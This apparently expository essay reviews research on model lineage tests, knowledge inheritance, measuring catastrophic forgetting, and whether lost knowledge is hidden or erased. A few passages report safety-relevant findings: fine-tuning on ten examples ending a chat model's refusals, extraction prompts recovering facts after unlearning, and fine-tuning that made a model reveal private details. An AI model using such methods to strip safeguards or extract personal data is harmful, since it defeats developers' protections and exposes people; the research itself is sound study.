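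For language models, Shang and colleagues used children that other developers had published on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Their test identified 97% of true pairs in the Llama 3.1 8B family and 99% in the Qwen2.5 1.5B family, with false positives in 2% and 1% of cases. A later method by Yu and Wang, which compares only weights, identified about 80% in both families, with false positives in 33% and 21% of cases. On 20 more models from the Phi-4, Qwen-3, Mistral and Gemma families, Shang and colleagues' test identified 98–99% of true pairs, with false positives in 1–3% of cases.

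Telling a parent from a more distant relative is harder, and it matters when someone falsely claims credit for a model. In the Llama family, the test had an AUC of 0.977, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one.

That figure depends on two substitutions. Meta has not published Llama's initial weights, so Shang and colleagues used the published Llama 3.1 8B as θ_0, its fine-tuned versions as parents, and further fine-tuned versions of those as children. They also used siblings in place of grandparents, because both are two rounds of fine-tuning away from the child. But a sibling is not an ancestor of the child, so the 0.977 is weak evidence that the test would reject a real grandparent.

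### Does knowledge really balance?

The test works well as a detector. The theory behind it is much less convincing.

Shang and colleagues state a theorem that the balance is a necessary condition for descent, meaning that every true child must satisfy it. Satisfying it does not prove descent, because an unrelated model might satisfy it too. They try to rule this out in their proof by arguing that the weight difference between unrelated models does not come from fine-tuning and therefore cannot have the disentangled structure that task arithmetic needs. But this assumes that only descendants can satisfy the balance, which is what they need to prove.

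The assumption is false in the two-weight model. If an unrelated model has weights (5,3), the evolution model has weights (0,0) + (1,1) − (5,3) = (−4,−2). On the input (1,0), the unrelated model outputs 5 and the evolution model outputs −4, which add up to the parent's 1. On (1,1), they output 8 and −6, which add up to the parent's 2. Any other weights would balance too, because the evolution model is defined so that θ_C + θ_Δ = θ_0 + θ_P for every θ_C. The balance therefore can't distinguish a child from an unrelated model when the models are linear.

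Large networks are not linear, so the balance can fail for them. It presumably fails more badly when the models are unrelated, plausibly because their weights are farther apart. A true child's weights are close to its parent's, so θ_P − θ_C is small and the evolution model behaves much like the network at θ_0. Subtracting an unrelated model's distant weights produces a network unlike anything that training would create. If this is right, the test detects closeness in the weights through its effect on the models' responses, and it would work whether or not knowledge is conserved.

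The strongest evidence against a literal balance comes from Shang and colleagues' own experiment. They removed one part of the method at a time, using MobileNet-V2, another image classifier. The full test recognised 99% of true pairs. Without the evolution model, it recognised 66%. When they kept the evolution model but replaced the fusion network with the plain sum h_C + h_Δ, as the balance equation would suggest, the test recognised only 43%, fewer than when it ignored one of the two portions.

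Shang and colleagues explain that the extracted features are noisy and that the evolution model only approximates what fine-tuning changed. That may be so, but they train the fusion network to produce a match, using pairs whose relationship they already know. Its success on new pairs shows that true pairs share a learnable pattern, but it is not evidence that the parent's knowledge equals the sum of the other two.

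A score of 0.55 for a grandparent doesn't mean that the grandchild kept 55% of anything. Shang and colleagues attribute the fall in scores across generations to the gradual loss of inherited knowledge, but the way the networks were trained may also have lowered the scores. The networks learned to give low scores to "non-direct pairs", a term that elsewhere in the paper covers distant relatives as well as unrelated models, so these pairs may have included grandparents.

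In another experiment, Shang and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers repeatedly, either on new categories from the parent's own image dataset or on pictures of dogs from a different one. The score fell with each round, but the choice of images made only a marginal difference. The score therefore seems to depend mainly on the amount of fine-tuning, whereas a measure of which knowledge survived should depend on what the child was learning.

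Even a perfect score of this type could not show which facts survived, because the encoder averages over all the probe inputs. A child that had lost its parent's knowledge of geography could receive the same score as one that had lost its knowledge of medicine. Finding out which facts each child kept requires asking it about them one by one.

Distillation, which trains a new network to reproduce an existing network's outputs, complicates lineage testing because the new network inherits no weights. Shang and colleagues considered a thief who uses it to hide a stolen model. They distilled a stolen descendant into a small network with a different design. To test this student, they then distilled it back into a network with the parent's design and starting weights. The original parent classified 90% of images correctly. The test recognised the connection in 76% of cases when the student classified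 65% of images correctly, and in 36% of cases when it classified 49% correctly.

This helps an owner catch the thief, but it is a problem for the theorem because neither distilled network was fine-tuned from the parent. Both learned enough of the parent's behaviour from its outputs alone to pass a test that only descendants were supposed to pass.

### Inheritance through outputs and text

Researchers also use outputs to pass on knowledge deliberately. Qin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Inheritance for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained a language model with 355 million weights partly on ordinary text and partly on the probabilities that a teacher with 125 million weights assigned to missing words. They gradually reduced the teacher's influence to zero. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the right word, and lower is better. The student ended with a perplexity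 of 3.41, compared with 3.58 for the same model trained without a teacher and 4.18 for the teacher. Following the teacher throughout training made the student worse. A student can therefore surpass its teacher if it also learns from real text.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) replaced the real text with text generated by the parent without a prompt. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a model with 600 million weights, fine-tuned to write out a program for training its own offspring. The child had the same design but started from random weights. Hintze trained it to match both the tokens the parent picked and the probabilities the parent gave to all possible tokens at each step. The child also trained repeatedly on the program.

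To compare the two models, Hintze used seven standard tests and computed

recovery = (child's accuracy − chance) / (parent's accuracy − chance)

On a four-choice test, chance is 25%. If the parent scored 65% and the child 45%, they would be 40 and 20 points above chance, so recovery would be 20/40, or 0.5. After 2 billion tokens, recovery averaged 0.36, or about a third of the parent's margin over chance.

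Recovery varied widely by task. It was 0.78 on science questions that come with a helpful paragraph, about 0.5 on easier science questions without one, and 0.12 on working out what a pronoun refers to. It was zero on the hardest science questions, but the parent was only 14 points above chance on those. The child passed 39% of its attempts at easy programming tasks and none at hard ones, while the parent passed 81% and 34%. Yet the child could reproduce the training program almost perfectly, and many of its copies were exact.

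The parent answered 79 of 100 factual questions correctly, and the child answered 28. Hintze sorted the parent's 79 facts by the probability the parent assigned to the right answer. The child kept half of the third with the highest probabilities and a quarter of the rest, so inheritance was selective when measured by the share of facts kept.

The margin between right and wrong answers is a likely explanation. Suppose the parent gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and imperfect copying moves 0.2 of that to a wrong answer. The right answer is still the most probable, at 0.7, because the wrong answer can have at most 0.3. If the parent had given 0.45 to the right answer and 0.35 to a wrong one, the same error would leave the right answer at 0.25 and the wrong one at 0.55, so the child would get the question wrong. What the parent happens to write also matters. The child predicted the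 same next token as the parent for 71% of tokens in the parent's own samples, but for only 42% in the answers to the factual questions.

Hintze's measurements also allow a direct comparison with inheritance through weights, because the parent was itself fine-tuned from the published Qwen model. The parent and the published model agreed on 92–94% of next tokens. Hintze used a KL penalty to keep the parent close to the original, which makes fine-tuning look somewhat better in this comparison, but the difference between inheritance through weights and through text is still large. Qwen's developers had pretrained the original on about 36 trillion tokens, and copying the weights passes on the results of all that training at once. The child that learned from text had about 1/18,000 as many tokens.

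More text would probably have closed part of the gap. Hintze's fitted curves suggest that a child trained on 100 billion tokens would answer 76 of the 100 questions. The curve for average recovery levels off at 0.41, but a straight line fits the same data about equally well, so it is unclear whether recovery has a ceiling.

A fact that a child taught through text cannot produce may therefore never have reached its weights, whereas a fine-tuned child started with it.

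## Counting what was forgotten, item by item

Researchers can find out what a fine-tuned model has lost by asking it and its parent the same questions and seeing which answers changed. Many studies compare only average scores, but a model that loses 10 correct answers on a 100-question test and gains 10 others has the same average as its parent.

Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned a four-billion-weight model on 256 medical questions and then gave it four tests on other subjects. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points. A stable score on one test can also coincide with a large loss on another. In *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), an 80-billion-weight model fine-tuned on legal data scored 0.4% higher on a standard knowledge test,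 but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

Some measures partly solve the problem. *InstructReplay* (2026) defines forgetting as the average decline over five benchmarks (standard tests), counting any improvement as zero. A gain on one benchmark then can't offset a loss on another, but within each benchmark, questions the model newly gets right still offset those it newly gets wrong.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that facts are not interchangeable, because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore compare the two models item by item, where an item is a single test question:

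F = items that go from right to wrong / all items

BT = items that go from wrong to right / all items

F measures forgetting and BT measures backward transfer. In 2017, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined backward transfer for whole tasks, as the effect of new training on the score for an earlier task. The change in that score equals BT − F, so the score can stay the same even when both are large.

F is the number of items the parent got right and the child gets wrong, divided by all items, whereas the share kept is divided only by the items the parent got right. If a parent scores 80% and its child keeps 87.5% of those correct answers, F is 0.80 × 0.125, or 10%. Neither measure changes when the margin on a fact shrinks but the answer is still right.

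### Subtracting the lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a parent model may answer a question correctly by chance and its child may answer it incorrectly. This looks like forgetting, even though the child lost no knowledge. If both models answered yes-or-no questions at random, F, the share of questions the parent gets right and the child gets wrong, would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. There is then one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong ones. If the parent's accuracy is a_P, its share of lucky answers is (1 − a_P)/(k − 1). A lucky answer counts as forgetting if the child gets that item wrong, and the child's overall error rate is 1 − a_C. This gives

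F_chance = (1 − a_P)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_C)

F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0)

F_max = max((k × a_P − 1)/(k − 1), 0)

F_max is the parent's accuracy excluding lucky guesses, which is the most the child could forget. The correction for backward transfer subtracts an amount equal to F_chance, because under these assumptions a wrong guess followed by a lucky one is as likely as the reverse.

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and 10% of items go from right to wrong. The parent's lucky answers make up 0.20/3, or 6.7%, of items. Multiplying that share by the child's error rate of 0.30 gives an F_chance of 2%, and subtracting this from the 10% leaves an F_true of 8%. F_max is 73.3%. Harmon and colleagues use the same example and give the corrected figure as "about 6%" in their 2025 preprint and in the conference version, but their formula gives 8%.

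### When guesses are not random or independent

One of the correction's two assumptions is that a model without the answer chooses uniformly among all the options. A model that can rule out two of the four will guess right half the time. If the parent in the example could do this, it would have as many lucky answers as wrong ones, 20% instead of 6.7%. F_chance would rise to 6% and F_true would fall to 4%. A common misconception has the opposite effect if it leads the model to the same wrong option every time, because the model then gets few lucky answers and the formula subtracts too much.

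The other assumption is that the parent and child guess independently, but a child inherits its parent's biases. If the parent picks option C on weak evidence, the child will often pick C too, so a lucky guess stays correct and the formula again subtracts too much.

The formula can also subtract too little, because it applies the child's error rate on the whole test to the parent's lucky guesses. The parent didn't know the answers to those questions, and the child probably doesn't know most of them either. When the child guesses afresh among four options, it gets about 75% of such questions wrong. Suppose the child knows the same 73.3% of answers as its parent, and both guess independently at the rest. Both score 80%, and 5% of items go from right to wrong even though the child has forgotten nothing. The formula uses the child's overall error rate of 20%, so it subtracts only 1.3% and counts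 the other 3.7% as forgotten.

The error seems to be smaller in real models. Intellect-2, a model with 32 billion weights, showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that training hardly changed it. They also ran each test with at least three random seeds and tried a stricter count that included only items on which two runs agreed both before and after training. The results correlated closely with F_true. Forgetting of 2% or 3% is therefore weak evidence of a real loss, but random guessing is unlikely to explain 20%.

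Guessing can also hide forgetting, and the correction doesn't account for this. In the example, the F_max formula puts the child's real knowledge at 60%, compared with 73.3% for the parent. This drop of 13.3 points is well above the F_true of 8%, because a child that has forgotten an answer still guesses it right a quarter of the time. F_true is a corrected count of changed answers, so it can differ considerably from the number of facts lost.

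### What the children lost and gained

Harmon and colleagues applied their measures to nearly 30 pairs of published models, mostly from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They divided the benchmarks, which number 12 in the main text and 18 in the appendix, into nearly 100 smaller tests. They call forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%. The table gives the lowest and highest overall results for each kind of training, after the correction for guessing. Instruction tuning teaches a model to respond to requests, and reasoning training teaches it to work through a problem before answering.

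| Training | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training from a base model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

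Most of these child models forgot something, but few forgot a large part of their parents' knowledge. The 21.4% comes from a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, and the other four in its row forgot less than 10%. Training on little data reliably caused little forgetting. Training on a lot of data gave widely varying results, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the variation. SFT and RL did not differ systematically, and merging a child's weights with its parent's did not reliably reduce forgetting.

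The largest gains were in mathematics and logic. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama, a reasoning model with eight billion weights, gained 49.2% of the items in open-ended mathematics and lost 0.6%. Its parent had solved only 3.7% of the mathematics items. In logic it gained 28.9% and lost 4.8%.

The largest losses were usually in the groups that Harmon and colleagues call Culture and Knowledge. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% of the Culture items and 20.6% of the Knowledge items, compared with 7.3% in multiple-choice mathematics. But Culture consists of only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, and Knowledge includes counting objects and understanding short stories as well as general facts. The Liberal Arts group is a better sample of factual knowledge because it covers 19 subjects, such as history, law and geography. In that group, the model lost only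 7.6% and gained 9.8%. So the results don't show that fine-tuning is especially damaging to factual knowledge in general.

Larger models usually forgot less. When developers instruction-tuned the Qwen 2.5 Coder models, the one with three billion weights lost 13.0% of items and the one with 32 billion lost 8.4%, although the larger model had more to lose. In the earlier stage of continued pretraining on code, they lost 6.8% and 6.4% of items. Divided by F_max, those losses were 13% of what the parent knew for the smaller model and 9% for the larger one. Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size in seven models with four to 80 billion weights, but they also count changes in style and default behaviour as forgetting.

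### Why Luo and colleagues found heavier forgetting

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, reported much heavier losses and found that larger models forgot more. They trained models with one to seven billion weights on five narrow tasks in turn, using only the current task's data at each stage: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, explaining how sentences relate, and writing headlines. By the end, the largest BLOOMZ model had dropped from 48.8% to 33.1% in reading comprehension. On MMLU, a four-option test of school and professional subjects, it had dropped from 33.1% to 25.6%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

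Luo and colleagues measured forgetting by the relative drop in score,

(score before − score after) / score before

averaged over the five stages and the parts of each test. On MMLU this came to 18.4% for the BLOOMZ model with 7.1 billion weights and 9.5% for the one with 1.1 billion, so the larger model seemed to forget about twice as much. But as Luo and colleagues point out, models of all sizes ended near random guessing, and the larger ones had simply started higher.

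Corrected for guessing with the F_max formula, the larger model's MMLU score fell from 10.8% before training to 0.8% afterwards, and the smaller model's fell from 2.9% to zero. Both lost nearly all the ability they had shown on this test. The relative drop in raw score understates this loss because raw scores include lucky guesses. If the larger model had lost all of that ability and guessed at random, its raw score would have fallen by only 24%.

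The training also differed. Luo and colleagues created their child models for the experiment, with five rounds of narrow training and nothing to maintain general knowledge. Harmon and colleagues studied child models that developers had chosen to publish, and developers presumably discard many that forget too much. Harmon and colleagues also measured most of these models after a single stage of training, often on a broad mixture of data.

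Both studies contain evidence that broader training data reduces forgetting. In Harmon and colleagues' study, one child of a seven-billion-weight Qwen parent lost 17.7% of items after reasoning training on code, while another child of the same parent, OpenThinker3, lost 8.4% after training on a broader mixture. An earlier OpenThinker model lost 12.6%, so breadth is not the whole explanation. When Luo and colleagues added 10,000 general instruction examples to the narrow tasks for LLaMA-7B, its score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7% to 30%, compared with 26.8% without them. The heavy forgetting in their main experiment is therefore better evidence about repeated narrow training than about fine-tuning in general.

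### Forgotten answers and unreadable ones

Harmon and colleagues caution that F_true may include answers that the child still knew but the test failed to elicit. Backward transfer is similarly ambiguous, because base models often need carefully written prompts. An instruction-tuned child may gain items just because it responds better to a plain question.

Harmon and colleagues found several such failures by reading individual responses. When they gave code-trained models a plain chat prompt, the models sometimes surrounded an answer with program code and the scoring software couldn't find it, which made forgetting look large. Adding examples of the expected format to the prompt greatly reduced the apparent forgetting, so they used such examples for all base models. When the answer options were numbers, some models trained to reason about code gave the number instead of the letter that the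 test required.

Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, the model with 21.4% forgetting, often failed to follow the instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Its measured forgetting shrank when Harmon and colleagues used another language model to extract the answers from its responses. The overall pattern across models stayed the same, so formatting errors explain some extreme results better than the general trend.

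OpenMath2, an eight-billion-weight model trained on mathematics, had the highest forgetting of any model, at 28.8%. In multiple-choice mathematics, it lost 17.1% of the items, out of a possible 30.5%. In open-ended mathematics, it lost only 1.9% and gained 14.6%. It had probably become worse at taking multiple-choice tests, because a model that had forgotten over half of its mathematics would be unlikely to improve at solving mathematical problems.

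Even a loss that appears in every fine-tuned model may come from the test. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models trained to reason in Greek, all 12 fine-tuned versions scored about three points lower on common sense. The drop came from the way the test elicited their answers, although it "looked like textbook catastrophic forgetting".

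## Tests of whether lost knowledge is hidden or erased

Some of the apparent losses in published models were due to how the models were questioned, but a child model may fail even a well-designed question while its weights still hold the answer. This is called loss of access, or spurious forgetting. In erasure, the weights no longer hold the knowledge, and the model can regain it only by being taught it again.

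Two child models can give the same wrong answer, one because the knowledge is hidden and the other because it has been erased. Suppose that in a toy model the margin of London over Dublin is w + b, where w affects only the question about England and b affects every question about capitals. The parent has w = 4.6 and b = 0, so it gives London a probability of 0.99. Fine-tuning leaves one child with w = 4.6 and b = −5, and another with w = −0.4 and b = 0. Both have a margin of −0.4, so they give London a probability of 0.40 and answer Dublin. If we train the first child on the capitals of other countries until b returns to 0, it answers London again, although the training never mentioned England. The same training can't help the second child, which has to learn England's capital again.

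Psychologists drew a similar distinction in human memory. In 1966, Tulving and Pearlstone had students study lists of words that belonged to categories. Students who saw the category names during the test recalled more words than those who did not. Tulving and Pearlstone therefore separated available memories, which a person has stored, from accessible ones, which the person can retrieve with the cues at hand.

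Hermann Ebbinghaus had already found a way to detect hidden memories in 1885. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, and later counted how much practice he needed to learn them again:

savings = (practice needed the first time − practice needed the second time) / practice needed the first time

If a list takes 20 readings to learn and 12 to relearn, the savings are 0.4, the fraction of the original readings no longer needed. Zhou (2026) notes in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* that savings can reveal memories that tests of recall and recognition miss.

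Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) also used savings, or faster relearning, as evidence that a trace of the ones sums survived. But these sums follow a very simple rule, so they may just have been easier to learn than the unfamiliar sums used for comparison.

### Asking in another way

The easiest test is to change the prompt. Kotha and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuned models could regain abilities they seemed to have lost if the request looked less like the fine-tuning data. One way was to write the request in another language, because most fine-tuning data is in English.

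*Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) describes two other changes to the prompt that restored performance on earlier tasks. One gave the model correct reasoning for the question, and the other added a prefix or suffix unrelated to the task. The unrelated additions are better evidence of stored knowledge, because correct reasoning can give away much of the answer. But a researcher who tries thousands of prefixes may find one that produces the right answers by luck.

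If a prompt contains no hint and the answer is hard to guess, a correct reply shows that the weights still held the knowledge. A wrong reply is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because an untried prompt might work. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested models after training meant to remove facts about invented authors. Plain questions in other languages revealed almost nothing, while prompts designed to extract the facts succeeded in 73–84% of attempts, compared with 87.5% before the removal. The exact rates are uncertain because the automatic judge that counted the successes agreed with human checkers in only seven of ten sampled cases.

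Prompting can also fail to recover a fact because the model's weights don't contain it. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) studied a model trained to look facts up in a database instead of storing them in its weights. Raeesi and Roed deleted facts from the database, switched off the look-up and asked about the deleted facts in six styles of prompt. The model answered correctly in 0.11% of 12,228 trials. If a fine-tuned child did this badly on facts its parent knew, erasure would be a plausible explanation, though it would still need other tests.

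### Reading the internal states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's internal states, while the model's own weights stay fixed. It can find information that the model doesn't express in any answer.

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) used probes on speech recognition models that had lost their first language. They trained each model to transcribe one language, such as German, and then trained it only on another, such as French. This imitated the experience of children adopted abroad, who stop hearing their birth language and often can't speak or understand it as adults. To track the loss of German, they connected the model's encoder, the sound-processing part that was still changing, to the text-writing part of a German model. After 4,000 updates, the combined model correctly predicted the next piece of German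 text 25.9% of the time, about the same as with shuffled audio (25.4%).

Plantinga and colleagues then trained the probe to identify German speech sounds from each of the encoder's 12 layers. It did better with the German-then-French models than with models that had learned only French, especially in the first four layers. The French-only baseline is needed because the probe learns from its own training examples, and a French model already separates many sounds that German also uses. The study also included models that had learned English before French. These did better than the French-only models in the early layers too, so part of the advantage came from exposure to a language related to German. Across six combinations of languages, models that had learned the tested language did better still.

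A probe can detect information that the model can't use, and it can miss information stored in a form too complicated for a small classifier. Measurements of internal states don't always show that knowledge survives, however. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that small transformers kept traces of abandoned grammar rules after they stopped following them, but that these traces eventually faded too.

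A model's output probabilities can show traces of a lost fact without any classifier. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model 20 invented facts one after another. They tracked the log probability of a sentence stating each fact, scaled so that 0 is the original model's value and 1 is the value just after the model learned the fact. In 54 cases where training had simply repeated the fact, the final model failed every question about it, but the median value was still 0.69. Some of the remaining increase could reflect familiarity with the type of sentence, so the most informative comparison would be with similar sentences that the model never learned.

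### Brief retraining

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of these people and fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 people who weren't in its earlier training data. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the first set of questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

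Zheng and colleagues tested what was left by taking copies of the model from different points in training and fine-tuning each one for a single pass on half of the old questions. They then tested each copy on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps got nearly 100% of the test questions right, and a copy from the end of training got 96%. This scoring was stricter because the full answer had to be right, while the 10% from the original drop counted only the first token.

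The retraining was extensive, covering half of the questions about 100,000 people. No amount of training on that half could teach the model the answers to the other half, because one invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. As in the toy model with b = −5, training on other facts repaired something that all the questions shared. Zheng and colleagues call this task alignment, the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task. The missing 4% may have been erased.

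*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) builds on this work and argues that task alignment affects only the first few tokens of an answer, so fine-tuning the output layers alone can restore that alignment. Retraining only these layers is also a stricter test, because it can't add anything new to the layers below.

### The savings argument, premise by premise

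Many researchers retrain a model on the very material it lost, and infer from the speed of its recovery that the material was still there. The argument goes:

1. The child's performance on some piece of knowledge fell.
2. It returned after less training than a model needs to learn that knowledge from scratch.
3. Nothing else the child knew accounts for the difference.
4. So the child's weights still held at least part of that knowledge.

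Premise 1 can fail if the test was at fault, as it was when the Greek-language models in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* appeared to lose common sense. They hadn't lost it, so there was nothing to recover, and retraining might only have taught them to suit the test.

Premise 2 requires measuring how much training is enough. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a chat model that had refused every dangerous test request stopped refusing after fine-tuning on ten examples. Ten passes through ten examples of refusals brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. The speed of this recovery is hard to interpret without comparing it with a model that had no safety training. Zheng and colleagues say safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples, so ten seem far too few to replace it. But refusing is a simple behaviour compared with knowing thousands of birthdays, and a model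 with no safety training might learn to refuse these test requests from far fewer than 100,000 examples. Developers may use that many to make refusals reliable and well judged.

The most serious objection to premise 3 is that fast recovery may depend on general structure alone. Suppose a child model has lost every chemical fact stored in its parent. It can still process English, recognise the format of the questions and tell which words are names of elements. It would therefore learn a chemical fact much faster than a network with random weights, even a fact that was absent from its parent.

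### Controls for general structure

Zhou tested this objection with invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". Copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights went through one of three histories:

- In the learned history, the model studied the true pairing of Myrorak and zoridium.
- In the control history, it met Myrorak in a statement about a registry code and zoridium in a statement about something else, but never saw the two together.
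- In the wrong history, it learned a different element for Myrorak.

Each fact took a turn in every history, so easy facts could not favour one of them. This removes the doubt about Hetherington and Seidenberg's comparison, which used different sums for relearning and for first learning. All the copies then trained on the same stream of new facts. After 100 steps, Zhou retaught each original fact separately and measured how quickly the log-odds of the right answer rose:

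L = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of the right answer among the eight possible ones. The savings are the rise in L after the learned history minus the rise after the control history, averaged over tests at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. The savings were 0.177, and e^0.177 is about 1.19, so retraining multiplied the odds of the right answer by a factor about 19% larger if the model had learned the fact before.

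The wrong history gave no advantage over the control (a difference of −0.002), so practice in answering questions about Myrorak's element doesn't seem to explain the savings. Zhou points out that such practice could still have helped if the competing wrong answer did equal harm.

A model typically needed a little under four updates to learn a new fact to a probability of 0.9. Having once learned the fact saved 0.69 of an update compared with the control, or about 18%. This small effect is hard to reconcile with an intact fact that needs only a little retraining to reappear. Forgetting was also incomplete. Before retraining, the fact's log-odds were still about 0.4 higher when it had been learned earlier than in the control. The savings persisted when Zhou adjusted for this difference. They are good evidence that the weights kept something specific to the pairing, at least in this one model,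 but not that they kept the whole fact.

The speech models gave a similar result on a larger scale. Plantinga and colleagues retrained them on the lost language until they predicted the next piece of text correctly 70% of the time. The German-then-French models needed 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models and 12.8% fewer than the English-then-French models, so earlier experience with a related language explains only a small part of the savings.

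To locate the trace, Plantinga and colleagues swapped layers between models trained on German and then French and models trained only on French, then retrained them. The gap in relearning speed shrank most when they swapped the first four layers. These layers represent features of sound simpler than whole speech sounds, so the faster relearning probably didn't come from a hidden store of German words. Faster relearning can therefore be real and specific to a language even if most of the ability has gone.

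Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, used a similar comparison to study private data. They found that fine-tuning a model on data with no genuine private records could make it reveal personal details that it had learned earlier but no longer gave when asked. In one model, the share of details revealed rose from 42% to 63%. When they added the same weight changes to a matched model that had never seen the details, its share stayed at 13%, presumably through guesses based on patterns in the data. The weight changes therefore did not contain the missing details, and their effect depended on what the first model had already learned.

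Li and colleagues don't claim that individual memories remained intact. Recovery was much weaker when the details were random, so a partial trace combined with an informed guess may explain many of the successes. The distinction matters little for privacy, because a correct guess that depends on a trace of someone's data still exposes that person.

### Undoing part of the weight change

Anyone who has the parent's weights can also try to remove the damage directly. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, start from the difference between child and parent, the task vector. For each table of weights, they split this difference into independent components and rank them by size. They keep the few large components, which they take to carry the new task, and discard the many small ones, which they treat as noise from training. The repaired weights are

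repaired weights = parent's weights + large components of the difference

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models with three and four billion weights on seven tasks each, and tested all 14 children on nine other benchmarks. In 30 of the 126 combinations, the score had fallen by at least three percentage points. For these they computed

share healed = (repaired score − child's score) / (parent's score − child's score)

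If the parent scored 70%, the child 50% and the repaired model 66%, the repair would have recovered 16 of the 20 lost points, or 0.8 of the loss. The average share recovered was 0.81, and the repaired models kept 97% of the children's scores on the tasks the children had been trained on.

Undoing part of the weight change can be an impressive repair, but it has a basic weakness as a test of hidden knowledge, because it can bring back knowledge from the parent's weights that the child no longer had. Undoing the whole change turns the child back into its parent, which restores even knowledge the child had completely erased. In Abro and Tahir's comparison, mixing the weights of parent and child repaired 76% of the damage. Such results show which part of the weight change caused the loss. They are better evidence that the child still stored the knowledge when the part undone is too small and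 simple to contain the missing facts. For example, Palit and colleagues improved a language model's recall of old facts by removing just one direction of each weight update.

Failing to recover knowledge doesn't prove that it was erased. Zheng and colleagues tried to restore their model's knowledge of the original 100,000 people by subtracting part of the weight change from the early stages of training on the new people. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 11% to only 23%, or to 31% if they accepted more mistakes about the new people. Yet the same knowledge had returned almost completely after retraining on other questions.

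## How fine-tuning first hides old knowledge and then erodes it

A single fine-tuning run can first make a fact inaccessible and later erase it. Studies from October and November 2026 examine how training hides knowledge, how long the hidden knowledge survives, and which weights are responsible.

### Recall that collapses and comes back

Palit and colleagues designed an experiment in which hidden knowledge returns on its own. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies of two groups, A and B, each with 2,000 people and six facts per person, such as a birthplace and an employer. They randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for each group. Once the model had learned all the facts, they fine-tuned it only on 500 new people, whose answers all came from B's half.

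Recall of group B barely changed at first, but recall of group A went through three phases. In a model with feed-forward parts, it fell to 53% within 30 steps, recovered to 93% as the model learned about the new people, and then slowly declined to 75%. In a model with attention parts only, it fell as low as 12% in the first phase. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly with no sudden drop, reaching 94% after 1,000 steps in the model with feed-forward parts.

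As in Zheng and colleagues' retraining test, the recovery is good evidence that the facts had survived, because the new text didn't contain them. The ranking of the answers also suggests this. At the lowest point, the attention-only model got 12% of A's facts right, but for 86% of them it still ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half. The right answers ranked below answers from the other half, which the new text had made more probable in general.

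### The common shift

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues reduced the model to a small associative memory that stores each fact as a key (the question) and a value (the answer). The key of fact i is

k_i = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × e_i

where μ is a direction that all keys share, e_i is a random direction that belongs to this fact alone, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In a language model, the shared part would come from phrasing such as "The hometown of … is", and the individual part from the person's name. A table of weights, W₁, turns the key into a hidden state, h_i = W₁k_i. A normalization layer rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, and a second table, W₂, turns the result into a score for each possible answer.

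Training on a new fact b changes W₁, and this moves the hidden state of every old fact a whose key overlaps with b's. By the same rule as in the addition network, one step on fact b moves h_a by

−η × (k_b·k_a) × δ_b

where η is the learning rate and δ_b is the slope of b's loss with respect to its hidden state, or b's error for short. The overlap k_b·k_a is easy to work out. The shared parts contribute α. The individual parts contribute almost nothing, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. (In the 128 dimensions used here, their dot product is typically about 0.09, and it is as often negative as positive.) Replacing every overlap with α and averaging over all the new facts gives

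ḣ_a = −α·δ̄_B

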